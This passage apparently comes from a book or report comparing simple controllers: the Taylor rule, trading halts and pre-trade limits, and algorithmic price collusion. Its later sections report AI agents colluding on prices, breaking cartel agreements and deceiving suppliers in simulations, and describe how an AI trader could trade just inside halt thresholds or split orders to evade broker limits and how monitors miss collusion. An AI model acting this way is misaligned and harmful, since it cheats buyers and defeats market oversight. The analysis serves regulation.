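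Levin and Williams found a compromise rule that worked in all three models as long as the central bank cared about both output and inflation. Under this rule, the interest rate responds to inflation and the output gap but moves only part of the way towards its new level each quarter. If the central bank cared only about inflation, no simple rule did well in all three models.

They suggest thinking of each model in such tests as the view of one committee member. A robust rule may be nobody's favourite, but every member finds its results acceptable. The tuna commission ended its deadlock in a similar way.

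A rule that uses forecasts can respond to a jump in the price of imported oil before the increase has spread to other prices. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) tested such rules in five models, again all with rational expectations. The robust rules used inflation forecasts no more than a year ahead, together with the current output gap. Rules that looked further ahead depended more on having the right model, and they could also allow inflation to rise merely because people expected it to.

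Simple rules can also work better when the public is still learning. Levine (1992), in *Should Rules Be Simple?*, simulated an economy in which people had to infer the central bank's rule from its actions. A simple rule could then do better than the complicated rule that would have been best if everyone had known it from the start. Orphanides and Williams (2008), in *Imperfect Knowledge and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy*, likewise assumed that people were still learning how the economy worked. Simple rules did better than the policy that was optimal in theory, and about as well as a version of it that put less weight on steady output and interest rates.

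Adaptation can help a central bank control inflation, whereas it weakened the controller in the cod fishery and the British banks. If workers and firms understand that the central bank will raise the rate whenever inflation rises, they have less reason to build high inflation into wages and prices, which leaves the central bank with less inflation to correct.

Taylor and Williams (2010), in *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy*, concluded from two decades of such research that simple rules are often more robust than fully optimal ones. But these results come from simulations, and the best simple rule still differs from model to model. Cochrane and colleagues report that other researchers tried 100 pairs of coefficients in two well-known models. The best weights were 1.0 on inflation and 0.3 on output in one model, and 0.1 on inflation and 1.0 on output in the other.

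### The calm decades and two failures

The historical record seems to favour rules. Cochrane and colleagues compared the Fed's interest rate with the Taylor rule. In the 1970s, when inflation was high and unstable, the Fed's rate was far below the rule. In the early 1980s it was far above the rule while the Fed brought inflation down. From about 1985 to 2002 the two were almost the same, and the economy was unusually calm.

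They also cite a study in which Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan scored each period by how far inflation and output strayed from their targets. Periods when the Fed departed from the Taylor rule scored 3.17 times as badly as periods when it stayed close. The ratios for two other versions of the rule were 1.85 and 1.70. In a later study, the same researchers tried 400 versions, and nearly all gave a ratio above one.

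Two things weaken this evidence. A central bank can easily stay close to a rule when little is going wrong and has more reason to depart from one in a crisis, so calm may cause some of the rule-following rather than result from it. Taylor also co-wrote the comparison, so he had an interest in the result.

The financial crisis of 2008 ended the calm. The economy had been like the ladders tied together, which wobble less but can all fall at once. Cochrane and colleagues point out that the Fed had kept its rate below the rule from 2003 to 2005, which may have contributed to the crisis. But the rule uses only inflation and output, and neither showed much sign of the risky mortgage lending that had built up, so Hayek's warning about what nobody measures applies here too.

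The crisis also showed that the controller may be unable to set the rate its rule gives. If inflation is 1% and output is 8% below trend, the Taylor rule gives 1 − 4 − 0.5 + 2 = −1.5%. Central banks can't push rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. Two of the rules the Fed publishes compensate by keeping the rate low for longer afterwards. Taylor and Williams argue that the crisis did not overturn the case for simple rules, though it prompted research on this limit and on asset bubbles.

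In 2021 inflation rose quickly as demand recovered from the pandemic and supplies ran short. By the end of the year, American prices excluding food and energy were rising at about 5% a year. With output on trend, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 8.5% at that level of inflation, but the Fed kept its rate close to zero until March 2022. Consumer price inflation peaked at about 9% that June.

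Fed officials had judged that the rise in prices would be temporary. Taylor had defended the same kind of judgement for the oil shock of 1990, but this time it was wrong, or at least too optimistic. A simple rule would have signalled the problem earlier.

It is less clear that following the rule exactly would have been better. The Fed's rate never went much above 5%, yet inflation fell to between 3% and 4% by the end of 2023 without a recession, which a rate of 8.5% might have caused. Brazil's central bank started raising its rate a year before the Fed, but inflation there still reached about 12% in 2022, so acting early did not always prevent a surge.

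The Fed had also changed its strategy in 2020, after years of inflation below 2%. It said it would sometimes aim for inflation moderately above 2% to make up for earlier shortfalls. Economists disagree about how much this strategy delayed the Fed's response to inflation. In August 2025 the Fed dropped it and returned to a simple 2% target, which is easier for the public to understand.

### A check on the committee

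Taylor suggested that at each meeting the Fed's staff show the committee how its decisions compared with a rule. According to Cochrane and colleagues, the committee has formally discussed such rules since the 1990s, and since 2017 the Fed has published the results of several in its regular report to Congress. The committee can still choose a rate that differs from those results.

This is nearly the reverse of the insulin pump, in which a fixed limit overrides a more complicated algorithm. Here a committee can override the formula, which mainly shows when the committee departs from it. A bill introduced in Congress in 2015, which did not become law, would have given the rule more force by requiring the Fed to adopt one and to explain publicly any decision to suspend it.

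Central banks already use machine learning to help forecast inflation and search large amounts of text. Current AI could probably also do some of the work Taylor thought a computer could not, such as comparing spot and futures prices for oil. But an AI that calculated the ideal policy for one very detailed model might fail as the complicated rules did in the 1998 tests, and the public might find its decisions hard to anticipate. If an AI recommended interest rates, officials could use a published rule as the same kind of check on it, and ask for an explanation whenever the recommendation was more than, say, two percentage points from the rule's rate.

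### The five questions for a central bank

The Taylor rule sets the interest rate using inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between output and its trend. Inflation is close to the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and statisticians report it every month. The output gap is harder to measure because nobody can observe the trend. If officials think output is 4% below trend when it is on trend, the rule sets the interest rate two percentage points too low. A version that uses unemployment instead requires an estimate of the normal unemployment rate, which is just as uncertain.

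A change in the interest rate can take a year or more to have much effect on inflation. Taylor also noted that three months is too short a period to average out brief jumps in prices, but too long to leave the rate unchanged when a recession begins.

Part of the controller's model of the economy is in the simulations that economists use to choose a rule. Applying the Taylor rule then takes one line of arithmetic. When the committee sets the interest rate, it and its staff add their own forecasts, so the controller as a whole has at least narrow competence. The committee members also bring general intelligence to events such as a war or a market crash.

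Nearly everyone adapts to policy. Banks and investors look for profitable ways around a control, as the British banks did, while workers and firms adjust their wages and prices to the inflation they expect. These wage and price adjustments help the central bank only if people believe it will keep to its policy.

The results have been mixed, with long periods of low inflation and serious failures in 2008 and 2021. Cochrane and colleagues mention a study of other countries that also found worse results when central banks strayed from rules. People still set the rates at all these central banks, though, so we know only how committees did when their decisions happened to resemble a simple rule, not how an economy would do if the rule set the rate by itself.

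## Automated trading and the rules that halt it

Trading programs can push a price down in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for people to meet and decide on a response, as the Fed's rate-setting committee does eight times a year. Exchanges and brokers use fixed rules instead. Some stop trading when prices move too far, and others block a firm's orders before they reach the market.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

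On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down because of the European debt crisis. They fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints much of their summary.

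The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors who fear a fall in share prices can sell these contracts instead of their shares. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Standing orders to buy E-Minis had already shrunk by 55% since the morning.

The company used a program with a very short rule:

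contracts to sell = 9% of the number traded in the previous minute.

The rule did not account for price or time. It used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, which is often reasonable because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. The first 75,000 contracts were sold in 20 minutes. When the same company made a similar sale some months earlier, partly by hand and partly with programs that accounted for price and time, selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

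High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at very high speed, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once, so they soon began to sell too. Because there were few outside buyers, these firms ended up trading largely with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but as a group bought only about 200 more than they sold.

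All of these trades counted as volume. Under the 9% rule, the 27,000 contracts alone would have triggered about 2,400 more sales, although there were hardly any new buyers. Volume stayed high because traders passed the same contracts back and forth, much as catch rates in the cod fishery stayed high because crews followed the remaining fish.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By then, standing orders to buy it had dropped to less than 1% of their morning level.

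### A five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped matching E-Mini orders for five seconds. Terrence Duffy, who chaired the company that owns the exchange, described the moments before the pause to a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

Many investors leave stop orders, which tell the exchange to sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level. Selling had pushed the E-Mini down to 1,062 points. This triggered a stop order for 150 contracts, which lowered the price and triggered others. At 1,059 another order for 150 contracts took the price to 1,056, where there were more stop orders. Under its rules, the exchange paused trading whenever such a chain would move the price by more than six points, or about half a percent.

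During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

The designers of the rule had to know in advance that stop orders can set each other off, but they did not have to know why prices were falling on 6 May. Nobody knew at the time, regulators published their explanation almost five months later, and people still argue about the causes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing huge sell orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that these had contributed to the crash. The exchange would have paused trading in the same way whichever explanation is right.

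The pause didn't stop the mutual fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the other 40,000 over the next six minutes as the price rose. So the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return.

This is only one event, and Duffy had an interest in crediting his own exchange. However, slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month also show the rebound starting at the pause. Individual shares provide a rough comparison, because no common pause covered them. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture at 2:46:10, but Duffy believes that orders then went to other exchanges without comparable protection. Procter & Gamble kept falling for more than a minute, and Accenture shares sold for one cent at 2:47:54. A controller on one exchange operates at too small a scale if the selling can move to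 another.

Other simple controllers contributed to the collapse in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had set their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move so staff could check the data. This was prudent for each firm, but when many did it at once, some shares had no serious buyers left. The only remaining bids were placeholders as low as a penny, which firms posted because exchange rules required them to quote some price.

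After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled all trades made at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels, more than 20,000 in total. Few of the other systems in this comparison let anyone undo harm so completely.

### Halts, bands and limits

After the crash of 1987, the United States introduced a rule that halts trading across the whole market when prices fall too far. The rule was not triggered on 6 May 2010 because the Dow Jones index fell by slightly less than 10%, and at that time of day only a fall of 20% would have stopped trading. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and added price bands for individual shares.

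| Controller | What it measures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |
| Price band | A share's price relative to its average over the last five minutes | Blocks trades outside the band, and may then stop trading in that share for five minutes |
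| Stop-order pause | How far a chain of stop orders would move the price | Stops matching orders for a few seconds |
| Pre-trade limit | A firm's own orders and positions | Refuses the order |

For most large companies, the price band is 5% on either side of the share's average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can buy or sell the share below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops.

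Futures exchanges have similar rules. Outside American trading hours, for example, CME Group halts trading in S&P 500 futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Knight Capital and the missing limit

A halt stops trading in the whole market or in one security, while a pre-trade limit restricts the orders of a single firm. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had no effective pre-trade limit in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

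In late July Knight updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and did not retest the old code.

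On 1 August the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior employees saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block an order. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old code as well.

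Knight had a monitor and intelligent people looking for the fault, but nothing that would stop the orders automatically. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. Like the pump's limit on active insulin, it would have applied to the total, however small each order was.

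The SEC points to an even simpler check that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. Neither check requires knowing what shares are worth. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset capital limits or looked like duplicates.

A market-wide halt would have been a poor substitute. Knight was buying and selling in nearly equal amounts, so its trades probably had little effect on the index. Yet the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

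### The halts of 24 August 2015

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of assets, often shares, and investors can trade the fund like a share. Traders keep its price close to the value of the basket. If the fund costs $95 and the shares in it are worth $100, a trader can buy the fund, sell the shares and keep the difference, but only while both the fund and the shares are trading.

On Monday 24 August 2015, during a worldwide fall in share prices, American markets opened sharply lower. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) notes that the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund was more than 5% below Friday's close before regular trading began. The price bands then caused more than 1,000 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny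 on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, as saying that some of these products had apparently traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

If a fifth of the shares a fund holds have stopped trading, nobody knows exactly what the basket is worth, and nobody can sell all of it. A trader who sees the fund at $80 can't be sure it is a bargain and may wait, so the price stays too low. If the fund itself has stopped trading, the trader can't buy it at all.

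A fund's price depends on hundreds of other prices, and the halts interrupted that connection. Each halt might have been sensible for a security priced independently. The SEC also blamed market orders, which tell a broker to sell at whatever price is available.

### China's halt and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, all trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, trading ended for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule the next day.

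The prospect of a trading halt can make one more likely, according to a model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024). Investors in the model trade to share risk, and a halt prevents this. For example, someone who has borrowed money to buy shares may plan to sell some if prices keep falling. If the index is down 4% and trading halts at 5%, waiting could leave this investor unable to sell, so selling now is safer. As other investors do the same, the price swings more widely and is more likely to reach the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

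An example with invented numbers shows how fear of a halt could cause one. Suppose trading stops when an index falls 5%, and the index is already down about 4%. Investors would normally sell 50 million shares over the afternoon, slowly enough for buyers to keep up, and the index would stay near that level. Fear of a halt instead leads them to sell 10 million within a few minutes, which lowers the index by another percentage point and stops trading. Without the rule, the index would not have fallen that far.

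Chen and his co-authors report that their data support the model, but the evidence from China is mixed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* used intraday prices and found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Four trading days are too few to settle the question, and investors had other reasons to sell, since the economy was slowing and the currency was falling.

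If the magnet effect is real, it should depend heavily on how much a halt harms the traders caught in it. A trader loses almost nothing by waiting five seconds, so the Chicago pause gave traders little reason to sell early. Being unable to sell until the next day is a much more serious risk. China's thresholds were also close together, so when trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to end trading for the day. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen called the Chinese experiment unsuccessful but asked whether a different design could have prevented the failure.

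### Fast falls and slow damage

Halts work best when a fall is fast, visible and reversible. In 2010 the price fell because buyers had temporarily withdrawn, so a short delay was enough to bring them back.

A delay does much less when shares have lost value for a good reason. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide halts interrupted American trading on four days within two weeks, and prices kept falling until later that month. Chen doubts that so many pauses were necessary during such a large shock to the economy.

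Price bands also miss slow falls, because the bands move with the price. A share that loses half a percent every five minutes will fall by about a third over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day without reaching the edge of a 5% band. The fall might reflect bad news about the company or a campaign to manipulate its shares, and the rule would treat both the same way.

Some harm leaves almost no trace in prices. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders often buy the last few contracts available at a price just before it rises, so slower traders have to pay slightly more. The smallest possible price change in an E-Mini is worth $12.50 per contract. If slower traders lost that amount on one contract in ten, an invented rate, they would lose about $2.75 million a day at the average 2009 volume of 2.2 million contracts a day. Kirilenko and colleagues could not estimate the real cost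 because the CFTC closed off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

They also think this cost makes ordinary market makers, who are always ready to buy and sell, hold smaller positions. These traders can then absorb less selling, which makes a crash more likely. They believe crashes like the one in 2010 probably do little lasting damage to the market's ability to direct money and spread risk. Halts may therefore prevent the less serious harm while the slower one continues. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high would not trigger a halt either, since those prices may hardly move.

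AI could make both fast and slow harms worse. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then act alike under stress. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

Halts and limits apply to an AI trader as they do to any other program, because they depend only on prices, orders and positions. But an AI that learned the thresholds could trade just inside them, or try to profit by pushing the market into a halt. It could also spread its orders over several brokers, since each broker's limit covers only the orders it handles.

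### The five questions for trading rules

Controllers such as halts and bands measure prices, which anyone can observe but which also fall for good reasons. A pre-trade limit measures a firm's exposure, which is closer to the harm the firm wants to avoid.

**How late is the feedback?** Price and order data reach these rules within milliseconds, the shortest delay of any case so far. The delay is much longer when people have to respond, as it was at Knight. A gradual loss of ordinary market makers might take years to become obvious, and none of these rules would respond to it.

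The model behind these rules is almost entirely in the thresholds that people chose at design time. They revised many of these thresholds after accidents, whereas the tuna scientists tested their rule in simulation first. The rules do not forecast what shares will be worth, so they support only the weakest of the four conclusions about what a controller needs. However, a halt relies on the intelligence of traders or their programs. The exchange doesn't have to know the right price because it can wait for them to decide that the current price is too low.

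Traders may adapt to a halt rule by selling before a halt, sending their orders to another exchange or switching off their own systems. Each of these can make a fall in prices worse, even when nobody intends to get around the rule.

The Chicago pause probably stopped a crash, and a working limit would almost certainly have prevented most of Knight's loss. The halts of August 2015 disrupted the pricing of funds, and China abandoned its rule within days. This evidence comes from a few unusual days. Nobody knows how often a limit has blocked a faulty order, or how many halts interrupted a fall that would have ended anyway.

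## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

A trading halt responds to prices that move too fast, but pricing software in shops and online markets can also harm buyers by keeping prices steady and too high. Pricing software is common. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

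Competitors who agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which competition law generally forbids. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to respond if it cuts its price. The law mostly doesn't forbid this, partly because people find it hard to do. Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs can do it more easily.

### How two programs learn not to cut prices

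In the simulated market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both firms set their prices at the same time, and then buyers choose. The competitive price is about 1.47, which means that if both firms charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92.

Each seller uses Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. The program has 15 possible prices and remembers only the two prices of the last period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps a table that estimates, for every situation and every price, the total profit that will follow, with later profits counting slightly less. That makes 3,375 entries. The program has no information about demand and no way to communicate with its rival. In each period, it goes through the same steps:

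1. It finds the current situation in the table.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate or, some of the time, a random price. Nearly all its early choices are random and hardly any of the late ones are.
3. It earns a profit and observes the rival's price.
4. It corrects the one entry it has just used. With typical settings,

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

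An example with invented numbers shows how this can discourage price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge a high price and earn 5 each per period. Keeping that price is worth 100 to each, because 5 + 0.95 × 100 = 100. A price cut would earn 8 in the first period. If the rival did not react, the cut would be worth 8 + 0.95 × 100 = 103, so the program would make it.

Now suppose the rival responds by lowering its own price, and the new situation is worth only 90. The cut then brings 8 + 0.95 × 90 = 93.5. If the table entry for the cut starts at 103, three such experiences lower it to 101.6, 100.4 and then 99.3. Once the entry is below 100, the program stops cutting its price except in random trials.

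The rival doesn't need a plan to respond either. It loses customers when the first algorithm cuts its price, and it can win some of them back by lowering its own. If the values in its table also reflect that a few periods of low prices lead back to high ones, lowering its price has the highest estimated value.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone would not have proved collusion, because programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran each pair until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, then forced one to cut its price once and watched what happened.

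The other program usually cut its price in the next period. For example, it went from 1.78 to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Prices then recovered, in most cases within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price lost 3% to 4% of its total profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

After the researchers forced one program to cut its price slightly, both programs went even lower in the next period. A system simply returning to its resting point would not do this. The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Programs without memory, which can't respond to a cut, priced close to the competitive level, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits.

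To measure the result, they used

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0% is full competition and a gain of 100% is a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the gain was between 70% and 90%. The gain dropped to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, which is still high. Early experiments with human subjects rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later experiments did.

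### Slow learning in a simple market

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices change about once an hour. At that rate, a million periods would take 114 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train a program in simulation before using it. To test this, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to slightly below its original level in less than a tenth of the time the first training took. If the programs set one price an hour, that recovery could still take years.

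In some runs of the 2026 study, more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much sooner in the same simulated market. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes similar results for a version that replaces the table with a neural network. It also rates the original experiment as only a weak positive.

A second dispute is over whether the programs really collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated Q-learning sellers that had no memory of past prices and still charged too much. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), they traced this to each program updating only its estimate for the price it just charged, so that it learns nothing about what other prices would have earned. In a later working paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered that whether programs genuinely collude depends on how they explore,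 and that those that explore at random do learn to collude. Buyers pay too much in both cases, but a remedy aimed only at punishment strategies would miss high prices that result from poor learning.

The hardest objection to answer is that real markets may differ too much from the simulation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude, that collusion learned in training has broken down when researchers moved the programs to a different market, and that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing. Calvano and colleagues note that they left out lasting changes in one firm's costs. If costs could change this way, a seller whose rival cut its price would have to work out whether the rival was undercutting it or had lower costs.

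### German petrol stations

Field evidence has to come from firms that don't publish their software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but nobody had a list of the stations that used it. The researchers looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly and treated the date of the change as the date of adoption. They then examined margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

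Stations without a competitor nearby did not raise their margins after adopting a pricing algorithm. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose if both did.

This comparison makes the most innocent explanation, that the software only predicted demand better, unlikely. Better prediction should also have helped a station with no competitors or one whose rival still set prices by hand, but the gain appeared only where two competing stations both used pricing software.

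The study can't show what the programs did. They can't have learned from scratch as Calvano's did, because that would have taken 114 years. They may have learned faster, trained in advance, or followed a simple rule, such as matching any price cut within minutes, which would also make cuts pointless. The German data are good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that it does so by learning to punish price cuts.

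### Language models as sellers

A large language model needs no training period in the market, so the objection about speed does not apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being an AI.

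Within 300 periods, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit was the top priority, and the second added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but the first version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The added statement about lower prices gave the agents no new information.

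Fish and colleagues also tested what kept prices up. They reset the market to an earlier moment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 0.04 more on average, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. The agents reacted only weakly to each other's prices. When a competitor cut its price by 1, this was followed by a cut of about 0.10 in the next period under the first version of the instructions, and only 0.02 under the second. This fits mild punishment, but the evidence is much less clear than that from the forced price cuts in the earlier experiment.

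In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain, by the measure above, was about 43%, so the tendency remained after two years of progress. When the two versions competed, however, the agent that had been reminded about undercutting earned more, which gives firms some reason to choose instructions that lead to lower prices.

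In an experiment with a different kind of market, where sellers decide how much of several products to supply, language models divided the products among themselves without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) bases its own experiment on that one.

### Agents that run simulated shops

Real agents may be able to write to each other. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to earn as much as it can. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

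In one series from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, according to Inc. Russia. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5, whose water sales had dropped to zero overnight, matched that price, and Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six runs and broke 11 agreements. It also offered competitors wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it chose.

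Collusion varies a lot from one model release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 declined to collude, apparently because it expected a penalty in the simulation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only model of three to start price collusion. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that none of the three new models colluded in four Arena games, though all three deceived suppliers. Anyone relying on a model's good behaviour would have to retest it after every update.

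These results are closer to anecdotes than to measurements, because there were only a few runs, the models recognized the setting as a simulation, and they were instructed to do whatever it took to make money. The results also concern open agreements, which leave emails that a fairly simple monitor could search. The sellers in the other experiments left no such record.

### What a monitor of single prices sees

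Suppose a regulator's program checks every price in the market that Calvano and colleagues studied. Both sellers charge 1.78 in every period. The price is lawful, because sellers may generally charge what they like. It is also plausible, because sellers with higher costs or more loyal customers would charge as much under ordinary competition. The price never jumps, and it is below the monopoly level.

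Comparing the two sellers' prices doesn't show whether they are colluding, because competitors pay similar wholesale prices and watch each other, so their prices move together anyway. The price of 1.78 is collusive because of how each seller would respond if the other cut its price. As long as the strategies work, neither seller cuts, so the record contains no such response. The harm comes from how the two strategies interact over time, so checking single prices is the wrong scale, just as capping single orders is when a thousand mills use the same buying agent. The overcharge on each purchase may also be too small to distinguish from ordinary price changes.

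Anyone setting a cap on the price itself would need to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and on what buyers would do at other prices. Hayek thought no single observer could collect facts of this kind.

Reading the agents' notes is of limited help. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences of plans, and price wars appeared in only 239 of them, or about one in 370. The first version of the instructions led agents to keep prices high even when their notes contained no mention of a price war. Asking the model is no more helpful, since GPT-4 told a user that it would not help sellers collude. A shopkeeper who got this answer could use the model for pricing in good faith.

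The forced price cut is a much better test. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities who suspect collusion could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with a human manager. But this test requires a good model of each industry and a reason to suspect someone, so it suits an investigation better than routine monitoring.

### Remedies that do not require detection

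Regulators could instead change the conditions that make high prices stable, without proving that anyone colluded. Prescribing the wording of an agent's instructions is an unreliable way to do this, though it looks like the easiest. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should collude less. But when Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always better, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before, possibly because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

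*Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) proposes changing the Q-learning formula with a penalty that reduces the reward. The right penalty depends on the market, so someone would have to work it out for each one.

**Limits on data.** RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it used competing landlords' private lease data to push rents up. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing in a settlement proposed in November 2025. Under the settlement, the software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and it may be trained on such data only once the data are at least a year old.

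New York passed a law in October 2025 against software that pools data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. A California law in force since January 2026 covers all industries. It targets the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressure on others to adopt the algorithm's prices. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2024 would have banned pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' private data.

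A limit on data is a simple controller, because an auditor can check what goes into the software without judging any price. It deals well with the problem in the RealPage case, where one company could see the private figures of many competitors. But it would have changed nothing in the experiments above, in which every seller used only its own results and public prices. It is too early to know whether rents will fall under the settlement and the laws.

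**Platform rules.** An online marketplace decides which sellers a buyer sees first. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that show a seller to more buyers when it cuts its price.

This can work by making a price cut worth more than staying at the high price. In the earlier example, staying was worth 100 and cutting was worth 93.5. Suppose the platform sends nearly all buyers to whoever cuts, so the first period brings 9 instead of 8, and lets that seller keep the top position until a rival undercuts it by a wide margin. The rival can no longer punish the cut so easily, so the next situation is worth perhaps 97 instead of 90. Cutting is then worth 9 + 0.95 × 97 ≈ 101.2, and the high price is no longer stable.

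In theory, even platform rules that need little information can lower prices when sellers are patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, Johnson and his co-authors found that the platform may also need to consider past prices. If it considers only current prices, the sellers can take turns being the cheapest and share the profit. Favouring a seller that has already cut its price breaks up this rotation.

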